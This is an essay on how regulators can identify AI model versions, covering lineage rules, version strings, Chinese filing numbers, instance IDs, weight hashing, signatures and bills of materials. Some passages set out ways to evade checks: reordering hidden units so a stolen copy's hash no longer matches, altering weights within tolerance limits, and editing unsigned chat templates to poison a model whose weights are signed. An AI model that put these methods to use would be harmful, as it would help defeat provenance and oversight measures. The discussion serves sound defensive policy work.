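In a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, Pacchiardi and colleagues examine when a modified model behaves differently enough to count as new. They concede that the question has no objective answer. The study belongs to a collection that informed the guidelines, according to the European Commission (2025), though its views are the authors' own. For changes made by the provider itself, the Commission chose to judge whether a model is new by its lineage rather than its behaviour.

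Their preferred method gives each model a capability level in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences between two models. If a model M scored 5, 4, 4 and 3, and a later version scored 5, 5, 4 and 4, the distance would be 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. A regulator would treat the later version as new if the distance exceeded a threshold. Small changes in the same direction add up, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by splitting one large change into several steps, provided the regulator kept comparing new versions with M.

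The alternative is to compare answers to individual multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called CAPA, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose M and a modified copy each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly. Two unrelated models with that accuracy would agree on about 65 per cent of the questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓). If M and the copy agree on 90 per cent, κ is about 0.71, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

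CAPA normally uses the probabilities that models assign to each option, so two bit-identical copies of a model can score below 1. If M gives the correct option 80 per cent on every question and splits the rest evenly, two copies of M would have an observed agreement of 65 per cent, exactly the expected level, and would score 0. Real models are less uniform, but a model can still score below 1 against itself, so a threshold for treating two models as the same should start from the model's score against itself. Counting only each model's chosen answer solves the problem, although earlier research found that version less useful for predicting how models behave in practice.

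The two methods can give different results. A modified model may give different answers to many questions while keeping the same overall ability, or give identical answers up to a certain difficulty and then do much better on harder questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability levels because general-purpose models are supposed to be good at many things, and a few question sets can't represent them all. But capability levels can miss a change in how a model tends to behave. A version of M that no longer tended to refuse dangerous requests could have the same four levels as before. This gap is serious for a regulator concerned with misuse. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge it and leave it for later work.

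Testing every version would be laborious, so the study also considers predicting behavioural change from the money, compute or data used in a modification. It argues that this needs experiments first, because some training methods take far fewer resources than others for the same effect, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. Its classification lists no meaningful compute or data requirement for quantisation. The study suggests compressing a few older models to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and measuring the effect, but does not report running this experiment. It also leaves the threshold to policymakers, so it offers a way to measure change but not a rule that a registry could apply now.

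### The case for a broad lineage rule

The best argument for a rule like the Commission's has four premises:

1. Developers change their models too often for a registry to treat every changed file as a new model.
2. There is no natural boundary between one version and the next.
3. The start of a large pre-training run is a boundary that developers plan in advance and can date.
4. Versions from the same run have much in common that matters for risk, and the same company is responsible for them.

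If all four hold, a single entry should cover everything that a provider develops from one run.

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) observe in *Training Compute Thresholds* that frequent updates, especially at OpenAI, make new models increasingly hard to tell from modified ones. The start of a large training run, however, is easy to date because the developer has to reserve the computing power beforehand.

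The premise about shared risk is the weak one. According to Erben and colleagues, capability gains used to come mainly from pre-training, but developers now also get them from other sources, such as training data that other models generate and extra computation while a model works on an answer. Knowing which run a model came from therefore now reveals less about what it can do.

The main objection to the lifecycle rule is that one entry may cover versions with very different capabilities. Suppose M's developer spends another 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP rewarding M for solving difficult programming problems, and the new version can break into computer systems that the original could not. Under the rule, both this version and the weaker one that the outside laboratory tested are Model M.

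Defenders can reply that entries can be updated. The European Commission expects providers to keep documentation up to date throughout a model's life. For models with systemic risk, it also expects continuous risk assessment, with more thorough assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. If providers comply, an official who asks what M can do should get a current answer.

The reply works less well for questions about the past. An investigator looking into a break-in last March needs to know what M was in March, and an update that overwrites the old entry erases that information. In the opening case, the regulator might correctly conclude under the lifecycle rule that all three documents concern one model, but still not know whether the laboratory had tested the weights used in the break-in. To find out, the regulator would need M's entry to contain a dated record of each version,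 including internal ones, with that version's hash and test results.

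## Names, version strings and registration numbers

A dated record of each version needs a way to refer to that version. Developers and registries use designations, which are names, version strings or numbers that someone assigns to a model. A content hash, by contrast, is computed from the model's files.

The main advantage of a designation is that it can stay the same while the model changes. If a developer repairs a fault in a model's weights, the hash of the weights changes completely, but the developer can keep the designation. A regulator needs this continuity to reach the responsible engineers or to recall every version. The drawback is that someone must decide when a change calls for a new designation, and outsiders cannot check that decision from the designation alone.

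A good designation meets four requirements. It is unique, so no two models share it. It is lasting, so it stays with the model through updates and changes of owner and never passes to another model. It is resolvable, so a person who has it can find its record. It is bound to the model, so there is a way to check that a given model is the one that received it. A DOI, the permanent number that publishers give to articles, meets the first three requirements but not the fourth. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that nobody can reliably verify a claim that a particular DOI belongs to a particular object.

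### Names that developers choose

A marketing name often outlives the model it first referred to. It also rarely identifies a single model, since a product such as ChatGPT can run on more than one. Readers can usually use the name to find a record, such as the system card in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests, but the record may be out of date. Chan and colleagues found that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card from the original launch. Any program can also put a well-known model's name in a request, so a name in a server log is weak evidence of which model was running.

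Companies that sell access through an API, an interface for other programs, often add a date to the model's name. M's developer might offer "m-2026-03-01" and "m-2026-06-15", along with plain "m" as an alias that always leads to the newest version. Aliases let customers get improvements without changing their software, but they can make test results unreliable. If a laboratory sends 1,000 questions to "m" over three days and the developer switches the alias to a new version on the second day, the results mix two models under one name.

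The laboratory can avoid this by requesting a dated version. The dated string identifies a single version as long as the developer keeps its promise not to change the model behind it. Outsiders cannot check whether it does at any of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall studied. Once the developer retires that version, the string still refers to one model, but nobody outside the company can run it to repeat the test.

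Models with downloadable weights usually have a third kind of label. Platforms such as Hugging Face store these models in repositories managed with Git, a program that records every change to a set of files. Each recorded change, called a commit, has an identifier of 40 letters and digits. Git computes it from the stored contents and their history, so it is partly a designation and partly a hash. It is unique in practice and tied to the files, but it changes whenever a change to the files is recorded. If the developer corrects a spelling mistake in the description of M, the repository gets a new commit identifier although the weights are the same. Uploading the same weights to a new repository also produces an unrelated identifier. Comparing only commit identifiers would miss that the weights are the same in both cases.

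Users who don't specify a commit normally get the latest files on the main branch, which works like an alias. A report that gives only the repository's name has the same weakness as one that gives only "m".

### What a Chinese filing number refers to

All these labels come from developers or their tools, but China also routinely uses numbers issued by a regulator. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 generative AI services had completed the national filing by the end of 2025, and that local regulators had registered 435 applications. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) reports another 48 filings and 46 registrations for January and February 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, publishes the list. Applications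 already online must display the model's name and number, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), so a user can look the service up.

The Guangzhou government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, explains which number a generative service receives. A company that offers the public a generative service capable of influencing opinion must file it and receives a filing number. If the service directly calls an already filed model, the company only registers the service and receives a launch number. The older algorithm registry issues its own numbers, so one chatbot can have a number from each system.

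To get a filing number, the company sends the provincial office a safety assessment, details of the training data and other documents. It also supplies test accounts, some with its additional content filters and some without. Provincial officials check the documents and test the model, and the CAC then reviews the case before issuing the number. The guide's list of materials does not include a hash of the weights.

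*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 and describes companies fine-tuning their models repeatedly until officials are satisfied. The model that receives a registration number may therefore differ from the one the company first submitted.

Alibaba's app Quark has a notice to users, *夸克智能服务算法及模型备案公示说明*, which lists a model called 夸克曼 ("Quarkman") with the number Guangdong-quarkman-20231116. The number seems to consist of a province, a name and a date, which makes it easy to read, but it would still contain the old name if Quark renamed the model. The notice gives no version or size. It also presents the entry as information about *some* of the large models the service uses, so a user cannot conclude that Quarkman wrote a particular answer.

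A filing can also cover a product built on another company's model. In November 2025 the Beijing government announced that the "Mercedes-Benz Virtual Assistant large model" had passed national review (*Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing*, 2025). The assistant uses Skylark, a model from Douyin. Guangzhou's description suggests that a product that only calls a filed version of Skylark would be registered rather than filed, so Mercedes-Benz may have adapted the model. Either way, searching the public list for Skylark's own number would not turn up the assistant.

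One model can also have more than one registration number. Bit Wise reports that Baidu's ERNIE model has two entries in the algorithm registry, one for the consumer app and website and another for products sold to businesses. Someone who treated each number as a separate model would count ERNIE twice.

As far as the public can tell, a Chinese filing number refers to a company's service, so it does not cover models that the public never uses. The filings are based on the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), interim measures that do not apply to companies and research institutions that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. An internal prototype like the one in the regulator's third document would therefore have no number.

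Other organisations have begun to use the filing numbers in their own records, a good sign that the numbers are resolvable. Peking University's *校内大模型项目登记表* (2026), a form for registering AI projects on campus, has fields for the name, official website and origin of any existing model that a project fine-tunes, and for the filing body, date and number if the model has a filing. An official could use the number to go directly from a student project to the national record. But this part of the form has no field for the version, so the official would not learn which weights the student had started from.

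### Whether the number survives an update

The Chinese documents are unclear on this. The interim measures require companies to complete formalities to make, change or cancel a filing, which suggests that a filing is meant to continue through at least some changes.

*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, went further. It would have required providers to reassess safety and re-file with the authorities after important model updates. The national standard in force since November 2025 is *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. Its corresponding clause keeps the new safety assessment, which the company organises itself, but does not mention re-filing.

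Updates can still require a filing, because the interim measures still provide for modifications. But neither clause defines an "important" update or specifies whether a service that re-files keeps its old number. A service probably keeps its number through routine updates. Quark's notice is consistent with this, since it says the company may use users' conversations to keep adjusting the model but gives only one number, with a date in November 2023.

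Officials may know more than the list shows. Bit Wise found signs that the CAC stays in contact with companies after launch, though the sources contradicted each other and the procedures kept changing. If an incident report gave the filing number and the exact time, the CAC could ask the company which weights it was running then, but an outsider with the same information could not find out.

The designations compare as follows.

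| Designation | Unique? | Lasting? | Resolvable? | Bound to the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing name | Often not | Yes, often beyond the original model | Usually, to a system card or product page | No |
| Dated version string | Within one provider | Until the provider retires the version | Sometimes, to the provider's documentation | Only by the provider's promise |
| Moving alias | Within one provider | The alias lasts, but the model behind it changes | To whichever version is newest | No |
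| Commit identifier | Yes, in practice | No, any recorded change produces a new one | While the repository exists | Yes |
| Chinese filing number | Apparently | Apparently, through routine updates | Yes, to a public list | No, it refers to a company's service |

### Ships, missiles and copies

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) ship number does better on all four requirements. Under the IMO's 2017 resolution on the numbering scheme, a ship keeps its number when its name, owner or flag changes. SOLAS, the main convention on safety at sea, requires owners of larger ships to mark the number permanently on the ship. An inspector in any port can therefore read it and look up the ship's history.

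Under the same scheme, if a shipyard cuts a ship in two and adds a new section, the number stays with the part of the hull that encloses the machinery space. The European Commission similarly ties the identity of a changing model to one part of it, the large pre-training run.

A ship's IMO number has seven digits, and the last is a check digit for catching copying errors. To check a number, a clerk multiplies the first six digits by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 and adds the results. The sum must end in the seventh digit. For 9074729, the sum is 63 + 0 + 35 + 16 + 21 + 4 = 139, which ends in 9. A clerk who mistyped one digit would usually get an invalid number instead of another ship's record. A model registry could add a check digit to its own numbers with little effort.

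New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, limited each side to 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers. To help with counting, the treaty's protocol required each missile and bomber to have a unique identifier made up of letters and digits. The two sides exchanged these codes, and inspectors could compare them with what they found on a base. If the same missile turned up at two bases, inspectors could tell from its code not to count it twice.

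A ship's number or an aircraft's tail number identifies one physical object, but a registry number for model M would identify a type, as "Boeing 747" does. Anyone with M's weight files can copy them exactly to ten other computers, and M's number would refer equally to the original and all ten copies. The registry cannot tell from that number how many copies exist or who has them. The developer could make a tiny change to each customer's copy and number the copies separately, which might help to trace a leak, but a customer could then duplicate the numbered copy.

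Chemical regulation is a better comparison here than shipping. Under the EU's REACH rules, as McKernon and colleagues describe them, suppliers register any substance they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, along with its chemical identity and safety data. The registration covers the substance regardless of how much of it there is, and the quantity is a separate figure. To track copies, a model registry would likewise need a separate record of who holds the weights. That record could not be complete for a model that anyone can download.

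### Records that outsiders struggled to match

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model with downloadable weights, and advertised a high score on LMArena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The score came from "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not release. Meta's announcement mentioned an experimental chat version, but many readers thought the score belonged to the downloadable model. The experimental version had entered the leaderboard in second place, whereas the downloadable one ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

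The two versions had different designations. People confused them because they shortened both to "Llama 4 Maverick", and because no public record under the longer string explained what was experimental about that version. LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. A rule that only publicly available models may appear under a public model's name would have helped more than any improvement to the string.

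METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested early and later checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The word "early" places a checkpoint before the later ones but does not identify it, because a long training run has many early checkpoints. If two testers each report on an early checkpoint, a reader cannot assume that they tested the same weights, so a difference between their results could come from the tests or from the model. The developer could solve this by numbering each checkpoint it gives to outside testers and asking them to include the number in their reports. A model name and number, such as "M, checkpoint 41", would be enough, provided the developer never used the same label for another checkpoint.

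Anthropic's July 2026 incident disclosure gave no designation for its research model, and readers know the later label "Model 2" only from the company's *Risk Report*. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which identify a system within one domain, such as a single company's service, from global identifiers, which work from anywhere on the internet. "Model 2" is local to one document. The paper recommends being able to map a global identifier to the local one so that the people who run the system can find it. Global identifiers could also be mapped to the code names that engineers use inside a company.

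Developers have reasons to keep internal models anonymous, since a descriptive name could reveal a research project to competitors and sequential numbers would let outsiders estimate how many models the company had trained. A random identifier avoids both problems. If M's developer had called its internal model "7K4Q" in every document, readers could have linked the documents without learning anything else about the model. The regulator could hold the details in confidence. Companies may also not want anyone to link their documents, but that is a poor reason to withhold an identifier from a regulator.

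### Identifiers for running systems

A number assigned to a set of weights does not show which copy of the model did something, or on whose instructions. Chan and colleagues therefore propose identifiers for *instances*. An instance is roughly one chat session, with a particular user and that user's history with the system. Two instances of the same model can behave very differently, for example if an attacker has hijacked one.

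Each instance would have an ID made up of an identifier and attributes. The identifier has two parts, one shared by all instances of a system and one unique to the instance, in the form system_identifier:instance_identifier. For M, it might be "M-0615:88213". If an incident report included the full identifier, an investigator could find both the version of the system and the session involved. The attributes are information about the instance or the system, such as a system card, a list of past incidents or test results.

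The proposal also covers when an identifier should change. If the model behind a service changes, the system part of the identifier should change too, so the scheme would prohibit an alias that keeps its name while pointing to a new model. A fine-tuned system gets a new system identifier linked to the old one. When a user reopens a saved session, Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest keeping the old identifier, because the earlier history helps explain what the instance does next. When a user asks for a different answer and continues from there, the new branch gets its own identifier, linked to its ancestor.

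These rules make identifiers more precise but somewhat less permanent. They treat M and a fine-tune of M by its own developer as two linked systems, whereas the European Commission's lifecycle rule treats them as one model. If somebody has recorded the links, investigators can follow them to find all of M's descendants.

In one of the paper's scenarios, a user tells an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, to make scam phone calls. The agent creates further agents, possibly at several companies, which also place calls. If the telephone company has stored the agents' IDs, the police can follow the links between them back to the first agent and its user. The paper notes that IDs might only save time, because the police could also trace internet addresses, and that a scammer could choose a company that does not issue IDs.

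The proposal goes furthest beyond a plain number in its treatment of binding. Chan and colleagues describe three attacks, in which someone alters an ID on its way to the recipient, forges an ID in another company's name, or attaches a genuine ID to a different instance. They suggest existing remedies for each: encrypted connections, digital signatures, and standards that tie a statement about origin to a particular piece of output. With all three in place, a bank that received a request from an AI agent could check that the ID came from the company it named and belonged to that request.

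The bank would still have to trust the company, because an ID can pass every check and contain a lie or a mistake, such as a link to the system card of an older version. The paper sets aside the question of trust and recommends regular audits for accuracy. It also warns against treating an ID as conclusive evidence, because an attacker could misuse someone else's ID and get an innocent user accused.

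IDs are hardest to require where users run the weights on their own computers, because no company is there to issue them. The paper suggests a free automatic service, modelled on the one that issues security certificates to websites. That would help honest users who would otherwise be locked out of services that demand an ID. Someone running a stolen copy of M would presumably not apply for an ID, or would apply under another name.

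For these reasons Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mainly where AI systems make large payments or contact people, and they would still let systems without IDs use most services. This caution seems about right for identifying instances, since records of individual sessions also threaten users' privacy. The system part of the identifier carries much less of that risk, so a developer could print it in every test report, filing and incident disclosure. The regulator with the three documents could then tell from that part alone whether the developer considered them to be about the same version.

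## Hashes and signatures of model weights

A version label such as "M-0615" is reliable only if the developer attaches it to the right weights. A content hash is computed from the weight files themselves, so anyone who has the files can recompute it and compare. The most common algorithm is SHA-256, which reduces a file of any practical size to 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters.

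### How SHA-256 works

NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), a US federal standard, defines the calculation. A program carries it out in five steps:

1. It adds a 1 bit to the end of the file, then some zeros, then the file's original length as a 64-bit number. It uses just enough zeros to make the total a multiple of 512 bits.
2. It cuts the result into blocks of 512 bits, and each block into sixteen "words" of 32 bits.
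3. It gives eight working words fixed starting values, which come from the square roots of the first eight prime numbers.
4. It expands the first block's sixteen words into 64 and runs 64 rounds. Each round mixes one of these words and a fixed constant into the eight working words by rotating, combining and adding bits.
5. It adds the outcome to the values the working words had before the block, and carries the sums into the next block. After the last block, the eight words in a row are the hash.

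The text "abc" is 24 bits long, so the program adds a 1 bit, then 423 zeros, then the number 24, which makes one block. The hash begins with ba7816bf. A 5 GB file takes 78,125,001 blocks. Each block starts from the result of the previous one, so changing a single bit near the start of the file affects the results of all later blocks. On average, it alters half the bits of the hash.

NIST calls the algorithm secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a file that has a given hash, or to find two different files that have the same hash. The second property stops a developer from preparing a harmless model and a dangerous one that share a hash.

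### Hashing a model of many files

M's 800 GB might sit in 160 files of 5 GB each, beside a few small files that describe the architecture and the way the model splits text into tokens. A program hashes each file and lists the results in a manifest. M's manifest might look like this, with invented hashes cut short to fit:

| File | Size | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | 2 KB | 5e0c…91b7 |
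| tokenizer.json | 9 MB | c41a…07de |
| m-00001-of-00160 | 5 GB | 9f2b…e310 |
| m-00002-of-00160 | 5 GB | 03d8…6ac5 |
| … | … | … |
| m-00160-of-00160 | 5 GB | b77e…20f4 |

The program then hashes the manifest. Changing one bit in file 87 changes that file's hash, which changes its line in the manifest and therefore the manifest's hash. A single 32-byte value therefore covers the whole model. If that value doesn't match, the lines of the manifest show which files differ. If only the line for tokenizer.json differs, the weights are the same.

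An inspector needs the complete manifest to check one file against the manifest's hash. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this. The program hashes the file hashes in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one value, the root, remains. With 160 files this takes eight levels. An inspector who has the root and one 5 GB file needs only eight other hashes, 256 bytes in all, to confirm that the file belongs to the model.

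The saving is trivial for 160 files but large when a model is divided into many small pieces. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that divides models into blocks of 8,192 bytes. M would have about 98 million such blocks, and a flat list of their hashes would take 3.1 GB. With a tree, 27 hashes are enough to check any one block.

Sentry can also produce a separate hash for each layer of a model. If a company fine-tunes only the last few layers of M, the hash of the whole model no longer matches, but the hashes of the unchanged layers do, which is excellent evidence that the new model descends from M. Training every layer would change all the hashes and remove this evidence.

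Hashing a model's weights takes little computation. Gan and Ghodsi report that an ordinary processor takes up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion parameters. If they stored it at four bytes per parameter, M has 125 times as much data and would take just under an hour at that speed. Their hashing was up to 269 times faster on a graphics processor.

### What a match proves

Two different models could in principle have the same hash by accident. A registry of one million models contains about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs, and there are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, so the chance of any accidental match is about

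(10⁶ × 10⁶ / 2) / 2²⁵⁶ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶⁶.

The chance that two different models accidentally share a hash is practically zero, provided the registry keeps the whole hash. People often shorten hashes to make them readable. If a registry kept only the first eight characters, or 32 bits, a million models would produce about 116 accidental matches.

A match between full hashes therefore proves that two files are identical bit for bit. A mismatch proves only that at least one bit differs. Many innocent changes have this effect:

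- **File format.** The same numbers can sit in different kinds of file. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that only 6.6 per cent of those with weights used safetensors, the platform's own default format.
- **Splitting.** If someone repackages M as 80 files of 10 GB, every file hash changes and so does the manifest.
- **Metadata.** Many formats keep a description at the start of the file, and correcting a date there changes the hash.
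- **Stray files.** IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite models to make sure that they have added, removed or modified nothing in the folder, and to leave out the files that Git adds for its own use. Users who skip this can get a mismatch on perfectly genuine weights.
- **Precision.** Rewriting a two-byte number in four bytes can preserve its value exactly, yet M would grow to 1,600 GB and none of the old hashes would match. Going from four bytes to two usually rounds the values, and nobody can recover the originals from the result.
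- **Compression.** An ordinary zip archive has its own hash, but unpacking it restores the original files. Quantisation discards information for good.

Reordering is less obvious. Many layers of a language model contain hidden units, each of which computes a number from the layer's input and passes it on. For a layer with h units, each output has the form

v₁f(w₁·x) + v₂f(w₂·x) + … + v_h f(w_h·x),

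where x is the input, w₁ holds the incoming weights of the first unit, v₁ is its outgoing weight, and f is a fixed function. Since this is a sum, the order of the units does not matter. Anyone can swap two units, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, and the layer still computes the same function, apart from tiny rounding differences. There are h! possible orders (h × (h − 1) × … × 1). A layer of only 1,000 units has about 4 × 10²⁵⁶⁷ of them, and nearly every one gives a different file with a different hash.

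Engineers rarely reorder units by accident, but a thief could easily do it to a stolen copy of M, changing its hash without reducing its quality. Although hashes almost never produce false matches, they are nearly useless against someone who is trying to avoid a match. Finding such a copy requires methods that measure the weights or the model's behaviour.

### Quantised copies

Quantisation is probably the most common reason that model files on people's own computers match no published hash. Developers usually sign the full-precision weights, while users download a smaller version made by someone else. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether an outsider could link the two by repeating the quantisation and comparing hashes.

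Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories with files in GGUF, a popular format for quantised models. Two had no usable weight file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the quantisation. No file could have met this standard through its metadata alone, because GGUF has no field for the compiler and processor settings that Liu and Tsai required. They therefore also searched the repositories' descriptions. Nineteen named the release of the quantising software, but none gave the full settings. An outsider could obtain the original inputs for 148 of the 198.

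Liu and Tsai then tried to remake the files from four repositories that disclosed their inputs. Using only the published information, they could not reproduce any of the files they tested in the common four-bit format. After working out two missing details, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one type of processor and five of eight on another. One detail was whether the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into a single step, which changes the rounding. The other, which mattered for some of the models, was how many bits each part of the model received. The sample is small, but it suggests that the main obstacle to reproducing files is poor record-keeping.

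The obstacle looks removable, because one compiler setting produced identical files on every platform tested. The setting made the quantised model about 0.06 per cent worse at predicting text, and the software does not use it by default. For comparison with ordinary software, independent rebuilders can reproduce over 96 per cent of the packages in one version of the Debian operating system.

A simpler idea is for whoever quantises M to sign the result. Liu and Tsai point out that a signature shows who made the file but not that it came from M. A company that hides a fault in its copy can still give it a valid signature.

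Inspectors might also accept small differences of the kind that software produces without any tampering. Under Liu and Tsai's test conditions, an attacker could then have altered up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights at random without being detected. In M, that would be 800 million weights. Their statistical test did not detect a carefully targeted edit at all. If someone may be cheating, inspectors should require an exact match.

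### Committing to secret weights

A developer can file a hash of its weights without showing the weights to anyone, which cryptographers call a commitment. For example, M's developer hashes the manifest today, and the registry stores the hash with the date. After an incident two years later, an inspector hashes the files stored at the developer's premises and compares the result with the filed hash. If the hashes match, the files are the ones that existed on the filing date, and the developer cannot have swapped in a milder version since.

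A hash of the weights is safe to file because nobody could guess all 400 billion numbers, but short facts need more protection. If the developer filed a hash of the words "400 billion parameters", a competitor could hash every plausible figure until one matched. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number to the text before hashing it and reveals that number only to the inspector.

A shared hash would link the regulator's three documents just as a shared designation would, and an inspector could also check it later against the stored weight files. The developer would have to supply the hash, since a laboratory that sends questions to a service never has the files.

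The main weakness of a hash commitment is that it does not show which weights are in use. A developer can file one model's hash, store that model's weights for the inspector, and run a different model for customers or internal work. A matching hash two years later would prove only that the stored copy is unchanged.

A developer could also file hashes of several versions and, after an incident, reveal whichever version looks best. The registry can prevent this by requiring the developer to file each hash with a designation and a period of use. It should also require the developer to keep the files, because an inspector can't check a hash against weights that no longer exist. Until an inspector makes that check, the hashed file could even contain random numbers instead of weights. Hashes also don't help the registry find a model for which the developer never filed one.

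A hash tree lets developers show only part of a model, which they may prefer, but partial checks are weak. If someone has altered one of M's 160 files, an inspector who opens 16 at random has a 10 per cent chance of finding the altered file. There is little reason to check only a sample, since hashing every file takes about an hour and can be done without exposing the weights to the inspector's computers.

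One argument for keeping filed hashes confidential is that a public hash of secret weights would let the buyer of a stolen copy confirm it was genuine before paying.

### Signatures and public logs

A hash does not show who vouches for a file. An attacker who breaks into a download page can replace both the model and the hash listed next to it. Digital signatures address this. The developer publishes a public key and signs the manifest with the matching private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone with the public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly that manifest.

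The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has standardised the signing of AI models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature file that contains the hash of every file in the model, optional notes, and one signature over the whole list. The signature can cover weights, settings, tokenizers and data sets together. The signature file is separate from the model, so signing does not change the model's files or their hashes. The notes would be a natural place for a registry number, but they are not yet fully supported.

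Developers must protect a private key for years, and people lose keys or let them leak. Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need to keep a long-term key. The signer logs in with an existing account, such as a company email address, and receives a certificate that links the account to a key and expires within minutes. The software signs the manifest, and Sigstore records the signature in a public transparency log.

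The log's operator can add entries but cannot remove them without being noticed. The log is itself a hash tree, so if the operator changed an old entry, the root would no longer be consistent with the roots that other people had saved. A developer therefore cannot easily backdate a signature or deny one later. The developer can also watch the log for signatures that others make in its name. However, nobody checks whether the signed model is what the signer claims.

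Users have to specify whose signature they expect. IBM instructs them to check for the identity Granite.Preview@ibm.com. Without that step, the software would confirm only that somebody, possibly an attacker, had signed the files.

A public log has a drawback for internal models because each entry reveals which company signed something and on what day. The OpenSSF format also works with private Sigstore installations and with ordinary keys, so a regulator could run a log that only officials can read.

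According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), signers commonly sign only some files in a model bundle, such as the weights, and treat templates and configuration files as user-editable. A template sets how the software arranges a user's message before the model processes it. An attacker who changes the template can affect the model's answers without invalidating the signature on the weights. Signing and checking the entire bundle would have stopped the attack that the paper describes.

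Even complete signatures cover only stored files. In a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, Sharif notes that Sigstore's signatures do not cover a model's outputs, and that no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a specific model version.

### Bills of materials and adoption

A software bill of materials is a structured list of the components in a product. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, argued in 2023 that such lists should include AI models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published voluntary guidelines on the minimum contents of a list for AI systems. For each model, these include a name, an identifier, a version, a producer, a hash value and the hash algorithm.

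The guidelines describe the hash as that of "the weights or model file or other model related artifacts". Two companies could follow this and list different hashes for the same model if one hashed the weights and the other a configuration file. The hash can tie a list to a particular file, but comparing lists requires knowing which file each company hashed.

Most companies write these lists in one of two formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. CycloneDX has a component type for machine-learning models, with fields for hashes and ancestors and a "model card" describing the architecture and training data. SPDX 3.0 has an "AI package" with fields for the model's type, settings and training, and it records hashes and relationships to other components as it does for other software. Sharif objects that both formats record lineage without any cryptographic check. If a list names M as a model's parent, a signature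 would show who wrote the list, but the claim could still be wrong.

Hashes are also becoming a normal part of these lists outside AI. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published in July with agencies from several other countries, applies to software generally. Its new elements include the hash value and hash algorithm, according to a summary by Australia's cyber security centre, ASD's ACSC (2026).

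Signing has spread more slowly. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced the first full version of the signing software from OpenSSF and its partners in April 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and claims that it was the first major model hub to do so. In another document, NVIDIA says only that it has started signing and that complete coverage is the eventual goal. IBM signs its Granite models. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, says that Google's model platform Kaggle is adopting it.

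There seem to be no good public figures on what share of models are signed or how often users check the signatures. All the known signed models are ones that customers can download. The unreleased models in the incidents of summer 2026 ran on their developers' own systems, where signing would be just as easy but outsiders could not see it.

NVIDIA's examples include a signed copy of Meta's Llama 3.1, which users verify with NVIDIA's certificate. The signature proves that NVIDIA published those files. To confirm that they are the weights Meta released, a user would have to compare their hashes with hashes from Meta.

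### What a registry should specify

The EU form lets each provider choose its hashing method, so hashes collected through it would often fail to match for innocent reasons. A registry therefore has to specify four details in advance.

The most important step is to agree on a canonical format, a single way of arranging the weights before hashing. The registry could define the hash over the arrays of numbers in each layer instead of over files. A program would sort the arrays by name, then hash each one's name, dimensions, number type and values in a fixed byte order. A model would then have the same hash whether it was stored in 160 files or 80, and in either of two file formats. Some software renames or joins arrays, so the registry should supply a reference program that restores the standard arrangement. Quantised or deliberately reordered copies would still have different hashes. For a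 quantised copy that the developer releases, the registry can ask for a separate hash and full details of how it was quantised.

The registry must also specify what each hash covers. One hash for the weights and another for the tokenizer, templates, instructions and settings would work better than a single hash for everything, because a single hash would make the model look new after each edit to the system instructions. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 would share the first hash but could differ in the second, so an official could see that they have the same weights. If a misuse filter is itself a model, it needs its own hash.

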